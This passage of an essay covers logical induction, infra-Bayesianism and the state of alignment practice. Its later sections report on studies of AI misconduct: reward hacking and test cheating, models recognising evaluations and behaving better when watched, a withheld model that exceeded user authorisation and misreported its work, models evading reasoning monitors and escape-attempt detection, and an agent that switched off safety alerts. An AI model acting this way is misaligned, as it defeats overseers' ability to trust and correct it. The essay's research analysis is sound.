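- **Decision theory:** To choose an action, an agent has to compare what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a fixed program and a copy of it is making the same choice elsewhere, it is unclear what else changes when we imagine the agent choosing differently.
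- **Logical uncertainty:** An agent may know exactly how a machine works and still not have worked out what the machine will do.
- **Trust in successors:** An agent that builds a smarter agent can't check all its future choices in advance. It also can't simply argue that the successor reasons as it does and is therefore sound, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

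The agenda also covers agents that accept correction and machines that learn what people value. Logical uncertainty, which Kolmogorov's axioms don't address, arguably has the most complete theory of any problem on the agenda.

### A digit that nobody has computed

Suppose we have to bet on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, without time to compute it. A probability of 1/10 seems sensible. To apply Kolmogorov's axioms, we represent each statement by the set of outcomes in which it is true. If all the outcomes are consistent with arithmetic, a statement that arithmetic proves is true in every one of them, however long the proof. Its event is therefore Ω, which has probability 1 by Axiom IV. So the statement that the digit is a 7 has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, rather than 1/10.

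We could instead choose ten outcomes, one for each possible digit, and give each a probability of 1/10. This satisfies the axioms, but nine of the outcomes are impossible, and the model doesn't relate the digit to other facts. Suppose we add the rules of arithmetic and a formula for π, both with probability 1. Together they imply the correct digit, so if our events are defined so that this implication holds, the correct digit has probability 1 again. To keep its probability at 1/10, we need outcomes that contain contradictions nobody has noticed yet.

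De Finetti's betting argument has the same difficulty. If someone is willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that de Finetti's standard therefore requires a person to know every logical fact. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the underlying problem in 1950. Later authors proposed relaxing the rules of probability until someone finds a proof, but this doesn't determine which probabilities to use in the meantime.

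We need a method that gives mathematical statements useful probabilities before their proofs arrive. Getting the right answers eventually is easy. We can give every statement probability 0 and change it to 1 if a proof appears, which is eventually correct for every provable statement. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) describes a way to cover the remaining statements too, by taking a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic and giving probability 1 to each statement in it and 0 to every other. This assignment obeys the rules of probability, and a computer can approach it by repeatedly revising its guesses, but it never gives a statement an intermediate probability such as 1/10.

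### A market in statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed to treat probabilities as prices in a market. The market works as follows.

1. Each day a slow process adds statements to a list of proven ones. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.
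2. Each statement has a price between 0 and 1 that day. A share in the statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders look at all the prices so far and decide how many shares to buy or sell. An efficiently computable trader has to make this decision in polynomial time, so the time it takes on day n may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ.
4. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that doesn't contradict the list of proven statements.
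5. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a proof of the statement appears on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 and could lose it all, as far as anyone has proved. From day 10 the statement can only be true, so n shares bought for n/2 dollars are worth n dollars. The profit grows without limit as the trader keeps buying, so these prices fail the criterion.

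A trader can also exploit a market without buying a provable statement. Suppose arithmetic proves that at least one of two statements is true but proves neither. Ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof is on the list, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 under any remaining assignment. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day.

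Some statements are about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement is less than 50 cents". Traders should buy this statement when its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents places an order at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one places no order at some price in between.

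This requirement also helped them prove that a computable logical inductor exists. For any single trader, they can find prices at which that trader has nothing to gain by trading. They then combine all efficiently computable traders into one, adding more of them each day, and set prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

### From the criterion to theorems

Kolmogorov's rules for finite collections of events can be proved for the limiting prices. Each price converges to a limit, which is 1 if the statement is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If two statements A and B can't both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of their limiting prices. Otherwise a trader could profit from the difference day after day, as the opponent does in de Finetti's argument for Axiom V. The limiting prices therefore form an ordinary probability on consistent worlds, where a world is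 an infinite list of truth values.

Axiom VI needs no extra argument from betting. Suppose each event in a shrinking sequence is the set of worlds where a particular statement is true. If every event contains at least one world, we can select worlds whose truth values settle one by one, much as Kolmogorov did in his consistency theorem, and the limit of these worlds belongs to every event. So if the events have no world in common, one of them must be empty.

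A second theorem, provability induction, concerns the prices of statements before their proofs are available. Let S₁, S₂, S₃, … be a list of provable statements that a computer can write down quickly. Then the price of Sₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Statement n is "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2". We can prove each statement by running the program, but the run for input n may not finish until day 2ⁿ or much later. If the price of statement n on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the program to finish, make at least 5 cents and start again. The trader could therefore exploit the market while never risking more than $1 at a time.

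A third theorem gives π's digits their probability of 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which in its usual form are 3, 7, 61 and then a number far too large to write out in decimal. Statement n is that the nth of these digits is a 7. The statements are short, but nobody knows a quick way to predict which are true.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 if a tenth of the statements are true in every infinite selection that a trader can make efficiently, even using past prices. They prove that the price of statement n on day n then tends to 10 cents. Their condition closely resembles the one von Mises imposed on his Kollektivs, but covers only selections that a computer can make quickly.

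To see why another price can't last, suppose that the statements always cost 20 cents, so a bet that a digit is not a 7 costs 80 cents and pays $1. A trader starts with $1, puts half the capital on each bet, and waits for the result before betting again. A win raises the capital by an eighth and a loss halves it. After 100 bets with ten 7s, the trader has about $39, and the capital keeps growing in the long run. The trader may have to wait an extremely long time for each digit, but the criterion doesn't limit how long the trader can take.

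For π, the result depends on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians don't know whether 7 makes up a tenth of π's digits, let alone a tenth of every selection from them.

### Comparison with earlier betting theories

De Finetti ruled out a sure loss to any bookmaker, however well informed. The logical induction criterion applies only to bookmakers who work in polynomial time, called traders, and it allows losses to them if there is a limit to what they can win. A reasoner can therefore satisfy it without knowing every logical fact. The traders resemble Ville's gambler, who never goes into debt, but Garrabrant and colleagues use them to test the odds, whereas Ville took the odds as given and used the gambler to test a sequence.

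De Finetti's bettor must follow the addition rule from the start, whereas a logical inductor may break it for a long time. In *Logical Induction*, his seminar slides on the joint work, Critch (2016) pointed out that a rational gambler needs less built-in consistency than one might expect, because a good enough procedure for balancing bets will learn to imitate the rules of deduction that settle them.

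Critch added that such a gambler needs to be well calibrated only on bets that are settled quickly enough. (Someone is well calibrated if, say, about 80 per cent of the statements they consider 80 per cent likely are true.) Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on a single unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each statement. But if the fourth block is true, at least 90 per cent of the statements so far are true, and if the fifth is then false, the share drops to at most 10 per cent. We can therefore learn little from calibration on such a record about whether the prices were sensible.

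### Limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. The algorithm uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't choose which problems are worth thinking about. The theorems guarantee that its probabilities become accurate after some day N, but give no useful upper bound on N.

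Slutsky's objection that von Mises's theory ignores how a sequence begins applies here too. A market with absurd prices for its first million days can still be a logical inductor. Changing the prices on finitely many days never changes whether a market meets the criterion, so no finite record of prices can show that a system violates it. Engineering use would require a version with deadlines for prices to become reasonable.

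Some desirable properties are also incompatible. If every whole number has some property, we might want the probability of that general law to approach 1 as we check more numbers. No computable method can do this for all such laws and also approach fully consistent probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the requirement that the probability of every such law approach 1.

### Predicting other programs

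In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine proposed a use for logical induction that connects it with decision theory. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. The logician Martin Löb showed that if arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then arithmetic also proves S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes S true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves S, and both programs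 cooperate.

FairBot needs a complete proof that its opponent will cooperate, and an unfamiliar opponent may be too complicated for it to find one. Levine suggests that an agent could instead use the price of the statement "my opponent will cooperate" and revise it as the search for a proof goes on. The prices would have to become accurate quickly enough to act on, which the existing theorems don't guarantee.

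Researchers working on world-models face a similar circularity when an agent predicts a world that contains other predictors like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) introduces an oracle that answers questions about predictors that also consult the oracle. The proof requires a fixed point, a set of answers that remains correct after the predictors have used it. Garrabrant and colleagues had to solve the same kind of problem to find prices that still hold after traders have reacted to them.

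### Sets of probabilities

Logical inductors deal with an agent that lacks time to think. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, deals with an agent whose hypotheses leave out the true state of the world. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. The main guarantees for such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates why this is hard to arrange. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to learn the other's strategy, assuming it belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to the class itself. So if Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may have to be outside it, and Alice's assumption is then false.

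In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability measures. The agent judges a policy (a plan for what to do in each situation) by its expected reward under the worst measure in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

value of a policy = min E_P(reward), over all measures P in the set

Each measure in the set obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, but the worst-case values needn't. Suppose the probability of rain may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest possible probability is 0.3 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, which add up to only 0.6. The values an agent acts on can therefore violate Axiom V.

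New information causes a further difficulty. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and we win 90 euros if it is yellow or matches a second colour that we choose, either red or black. If we choose black, 60 of the 90 balls win, so our expected prize is 60 euros. If we choose red, the worst-case expectation is 30 euros, because there may be no yellow balls, so we should choose black.

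Suppose we learn that the ball isn't yellow and are allowed to change our choice. If we simply update every measure in the set, the probability of red is at least 1/3, but the probability of black could be 0. Judging by the worst case, we would switch to red, although we already knew that planning to switch if the ball wasn't yellow was worse.

Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the switch by recording what we would have won in the cases that are no longer possible. If the urn has y yellow balls, we record y euros. The value of black is then (60 − y) + y = 60 euros for every y. The value of red is 30 + y, which is 30 in the worst case, so we stay with black. In the full theory, each measure therefore comes with a scale factor and an added constant, and the constant records these winnings.

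### Tests and recent theorems

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on small problems in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. With a single measure, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

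In one test, the agent chose between two slot-machine arms. The first paid 1 coin with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change the probabilities at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 coins. It did better in the worst case than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but each of those was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all allowed combinations equally likely would also choose the second arm.

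In a harder test, one arm paid with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better arm was also a trap that sometimes cost 1,000 coins. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret in these results is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
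|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken assumption, but no better than one with the right assumption. In mostly safe worlds, caution led to high regret. An agent that chooses the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

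Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1, and a second contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the second box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the second box yields 10α dollars on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α. Taking only the second box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose accordingly. But its model already included the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. All the experiments involved few outcomes and no planning over several steps.

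Kosoy and Pathak studied whether an agent can learn such a set of measures efficiently. They used robust bandits, which Kosoy first called imprecise bandits. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) introduced the current name. In each round a learner chooses an arm. An adversary then picks any probability that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees the outcome. The learner doesn't know the hypothesis and tries to do as well as someone who knows it but can't foresee the adversary's choices.

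For one class of these problems, in which rewards and constraints are linear, Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that runs in polynomial time. Its total regret after T rounds grows roughly like √T, so with four times as many rounds, the total only about doubles and the average per round falls by about half. No learner can do substantially better. But several small generalisations of the class make the problem NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to solve it in general. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step towards the learning methods they think alignment needs.

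### Which practices do these theories consolidate?

Logical induction draws on several existing practices. People have long bet on uncertain events and checked forecasts against results, and they can do the same with many mathematical facts. The first million decimals of π contain 99,800 sevens, so someone who gave each digit a 10 per cent chance of being a seven, without computing it, would have had almost exactly the right odds. Much of the formal material also existed already, including de Finetti's betting argument, Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and a 2012 learning algorithm based on a prediction market. Logical induction added a single criterion that applies to every statement in a formal language and that a computable algorithm can still satisfy.

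People could assign a 10 per cent probability to each possible value of an unknown digit of π without this theory, just as they could price annuities without Kolmogorov's axioms. The theory would become more useful if it led to better predictions. When MIRI announced the result in *New paper* (2016), it hoped the theory would point to new ensemble methods, which combine many predictors into a better one.

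Infra-Bayesianism is closer to a consolidation of existing work. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley had already developed theories of belief based on sets of probabilities. Robust control engineers had been planning for the worst model in a set since at least 2005, and reinforcement learning experimenters can count rewards. The new theory reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when the set contains one measure, and robust bandits include a standard kind of bandit problem as a special case. But existing practice gives less guidance about which set an agent should start with in an unfamiliar world. If each of two slot-machine arms might pay with any probability from 0 to 1, both have a worst case of 0, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

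The other parts of the agenda have less to build on. In decision theory, mathematicians can check that two FairBots cooperate, but Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer for a theory to reproduce. Supporters of causal decision theory take both boxes because the prediction can no longer change. For the problem of trusting successors, engineers have methods for verifying programs. Soares and Fallenstein thought such methods could show that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running a whole war would be an entirely different problem.

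Researchers can't check even a definition of an agent against a settled set of correct answers. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair lists cases that a theory of agents and optimisation should clarify, including a ball rolling down a hill, biological evolution, humans, and a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. Researchers can compare a proposed definition with their intuitions about these cases, but they have no independent way to measure whether the bottle cap is optimising anything.

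## How mature is the practice of building aligned AI?

Researchers in agent foundations have few settled answers to check their definitions against. Companies that train AI models are better off, because they can put a model in the same situation as often as they like and count how often it does what they intended. The history of probability suggests four marks of a mature practice:

1. The same kind of case keeps coming up, as deaths do for an insurer.
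2. People agree on the right answer in at least some cases, as Pascal and Fermat did in the problem of points.
3. People can measure how wrong an answer is, as Bessel did when he compared predicted errors with real observations of stars.
4. Methods that work on familiar cases also work on new ones. Statisticians could use the normal curve for births as well as for measurements.

AI developers in late 2026 have many repeated cases to learn from, and they agree on what the model should have done in many simple failures. Their measurements are less reliable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Developers also cannot count on the next model behaving as well as the last.

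### How developers train and check a model

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it on feedback. In the best-known method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, the two answers' scores should differ by log 3, or about 1.1. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores. Since human comparisons are expensive, another AI model often makes them. Any bias in the comparisons ends up in the trained model. For example, if people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to flatter.

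Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as "tell the user if part of the task failed", and use them to produce training examples and grade answers. Written rules give people something definite to criticise, but somebody still has to interpret them in cases the writers didn't foresee.

Before releasing a model, developers test it with harmful requests, attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, and long tasks with tempting shortcuts. The tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) cover obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and not deceiving users. Most such testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The article also describes a 13 November paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a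 model behaves as a conversation develops.

Some researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. They can record these numbers while the model makes true and false statements, and look for a pattern that distinguishes the false ones. If the same pattern appears when the model makes a new statement, that statement may be false. But the pattern could reflect something else that differed between the examples, such as their subject, so researchers have to test it on other material.

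A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

### Ten failures with established tests

The clearest evidence of progress concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to fix by devising new training methods. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants).

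For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model's results on three to five sets of test questions. The score for each set was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a method raises a model's result from 60 per cent to 90, it gains 30 of the possible 40 points and scores 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is 0 if any one of them is 0. A method that achieves 90 per cent of the possible improvement on two sets and none on the third therefore scores 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60 per cent.

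Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

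For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents didn't know about. If the methods had made no difference, and improvement and decline had been equally likely, the chance of ten improvements out of ten would be about 1 in 1,000. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost all the failures in Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations over several turns. But when agents tried to improve results on only one set of questions, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

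For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

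The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many attempts also exaggerates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurements had a typical error of 2 percentage points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high by luck. Still, the comparison shows that trial and error works well for these failures. It was also cheap, since an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

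The agents also relied heavily on what people already knew. Nearly all (98 per cent) of their methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 study. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier literature, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They tried this in only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that work on sycophancy has accumulated methods worth reusing, as one would expect in a maturing practice.

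In a further experiment, closer to real development, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 examples, the agent brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The developers of Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, used more than 1.4 million human preference comparisons. But the agent was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final result, so the evidence is weaker than in the main study, where Petri served as an independent check.

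Chen and colleagues don't claim to have solved alignment in general. An August blog post about the work was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They didn't test whether the improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks. Their method also works by improving a score, so it can't be used on a failure that nobody has written a test for.

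Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect serious trouble on research questions that have no such score. If human reviewers decide which results to accept, agents under pressure to produce acceptable work will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. Using AI reviewers may not help much, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, models with shared weights and training data may well make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. In the study of ten failures, the agents and the monitor that approved their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

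A later review with the same model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had mostly resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating the review missed.

### Tests that models recognise

Developers can now compare many models on the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 sets of tests and includes reports on 78 models. In one test, agents do ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, and they suggest that some developers have become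 much better than others at preventing this kind of cheating.

The absolute cheating rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the same two Anthropic models did worse on a different set of tempting tasks, with Opus 5.5 cheating about 30 per cent of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10 per cent. A disagreement this large between tests needs to be explained before the rates are used to predict how the models will behave.

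A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is one reason for caution. On one of the tasks, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on a test it recognises can be about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

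OpenAI's researchers found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

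The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. It mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use. But many models guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Some took it for a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page and the model is supposed to ignore them. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will ignore the warning. Models that guessed the real purpose succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that suspected prompt injection.

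Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating its correct purpose raised the models' success rate substantially, and stating a wrong purpose lowered it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the real situations matched the test only approximately.

Repeating a test that models can recognise doesn't remove the error that recognition causes. Researchers also can't measure the error once and subtract it, as an astronomer can with a misaligned telescope, because it varies. Test recognition raised the measured failure rate in one study and lowered it in the other, and it changes from model to model. OpenAI reports that each generation is better at recognising tests. Inconsistent answers from a simulated tool may reveal the test to one model but not to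 its predecessor.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The low rate could mean that the model seldom cheats in general, or only that it seldom cheats when it suspects a test.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. The model had become better at persisting with hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety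 concerns*).

The decision is partly a success for the tests, which revealed a problem before release and led the company to give up a planned product. It is also evidence that the training methods are immature, because OpenAI had already trained and released GPT-6 Astra, yet that model's successor was more deceptive. Insurers' rules still worked when the life table changed, but a developer who trains a more capable model has to test again whether the old methods still produce the intended behaviour.

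The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did pass. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problems harder. Anthropic's results were more reassuring. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties. Both companies assessed their own models with tests they had largely chosen themselves.

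In September OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed measures for developers include not rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, limiting how often a model may recognise a test before training has to stop, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

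Such an argument is difficult because a monitor may miss escape attempts more often than other bad actions. Suppose a model tries to leave its isolated environment in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses 1 per cent of all bad actions. Multiplying the two gives 1 undetected attempt in 100,000 tasks. But De Moivre's multiplication rule requires the miss rate for escape attempts specifically. If a model that tries to escape also hides its reasoning, the monitor might miss half of its attempts, and the true figure would be 1 in 2,000. Developers therefore need to measure the miss rate on realistic escape attempts. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in at least some tests.

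The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research also found weak points in OpenAI's monitoring, including a flaw that agents could have used to avoid monitoring of hundreds of their actions, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

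*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, explains that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains its most capable models without live internet access. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company itself therefore judges that its methods for making models behave well are not dependable enough to use alone.

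### Is there a problem of points for alignment?

The problem of points was useful because people could agree on the answer and then use it to check a method. Alignment has several cases that might serve the same purpose.

The simplest case is a user who insists that 7 × 8 is 54. The model should politely keep to 56, and hardly anyone would dispute this, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants from an AI system. Tests of deception are similar. Researchers can ask a model a factual question in a neutral setting, then ask it again when it has a reason to lie. If the model changes its answer without new information, something has gone wrong. People agree less about what the model should do when a user asks it to play a character or keep a secret, since the user may then want a false or evasive answer.

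Cheating on a programming task is another good candidate. If a user asks an agent to repair a program and the agent edits the tests so that they always pass, the user has not got what they asked for. But some shortcuts are harder to classify. On one task, only the time spent in a particular function counted toward the score, and Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside that function. Peralice counted this as cheating, but a programmer who had asked only for a better score might call it clever.

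Warnings and planted instructions are harder still, because the same action can be right in one case and wrong in the other. Suppose an agent finds an instruction in a file not to delete a folder. The agent should obey it if a colleague of the user wrote it, but not if an attacker did, perhaps to protect a malicious program. Everyone may agree on both answers, and the agent can still fail because it doesn't know who wrote the instruction.

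Instructions can also have a clear meaning that their wording doesn't capture. Infobae describes an agent at OpenAI that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent concluded that this included safety alerts and switched them off. The instruction didn't mention an exception, but most people would reject the agent's reading because they know why companies have safety alerts. They would still find it hard to write a rule that gave the right answer in every similar case.

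In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked on a more technical candidate, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. If the tasks have known answers, researchers can hide the answers during training and use them afterwards to count the strong model's mistakes. AI agents did better than human researchers on this problem too. Researchers can agree on the score and still disagree about whether a weak model makes the kinds of mistakes human supervisors would.

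People agree much less about what a model should do when it has to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete records that the company may later need for an investigation. One person may want the agent to obey, another to refuse, and a third to refuse and tell someone. More data about how models behave won't settle this, because people disagree about what models should do.

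Even the cases that everyone accepts are less useful than Pascal's, because he could use the answer at one score to calculate the answers at others. Everyone agrees that a model should keep to 56, but we can't infer from that what an agent should do with a suspicious warning or an ambiguous instruction. Developers have to collect such verdicts one at a time, and nobody has a rule for deriving new ones from old ones.

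## Should agent theory wait for practice?

The contrast between the long record of checked answers behind Kolmogorov's axioms and the scattered verdicts available to AI developers suggests an argument against writing formal theories of agents now:

1. Successful formal theories organised practices in which people could already check answers.
2. Nobody has a comparable practice for aligning AI, least of all for systems smarter than people.
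3. So a theory of agents written today will probably miss its target.

Hilbert thought scientists should strengthen a field's foundations only after they had developed the field, so he might well have agreed that agent theory should wait for practice. Most people who work on agent foundations disagree.

### What a list of successes can show

The historical premise rests on four theories: the 1933 axioms, Turing's theory of computation, Shannon's theory of communication and the theory of quantum computing. All four could be checked against specific cases from the start. But four is a small sample, and it was not chosen at random. If one in five successful theories had come before any checkable cases, even a random sample of four successful theories would include none of those theories 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

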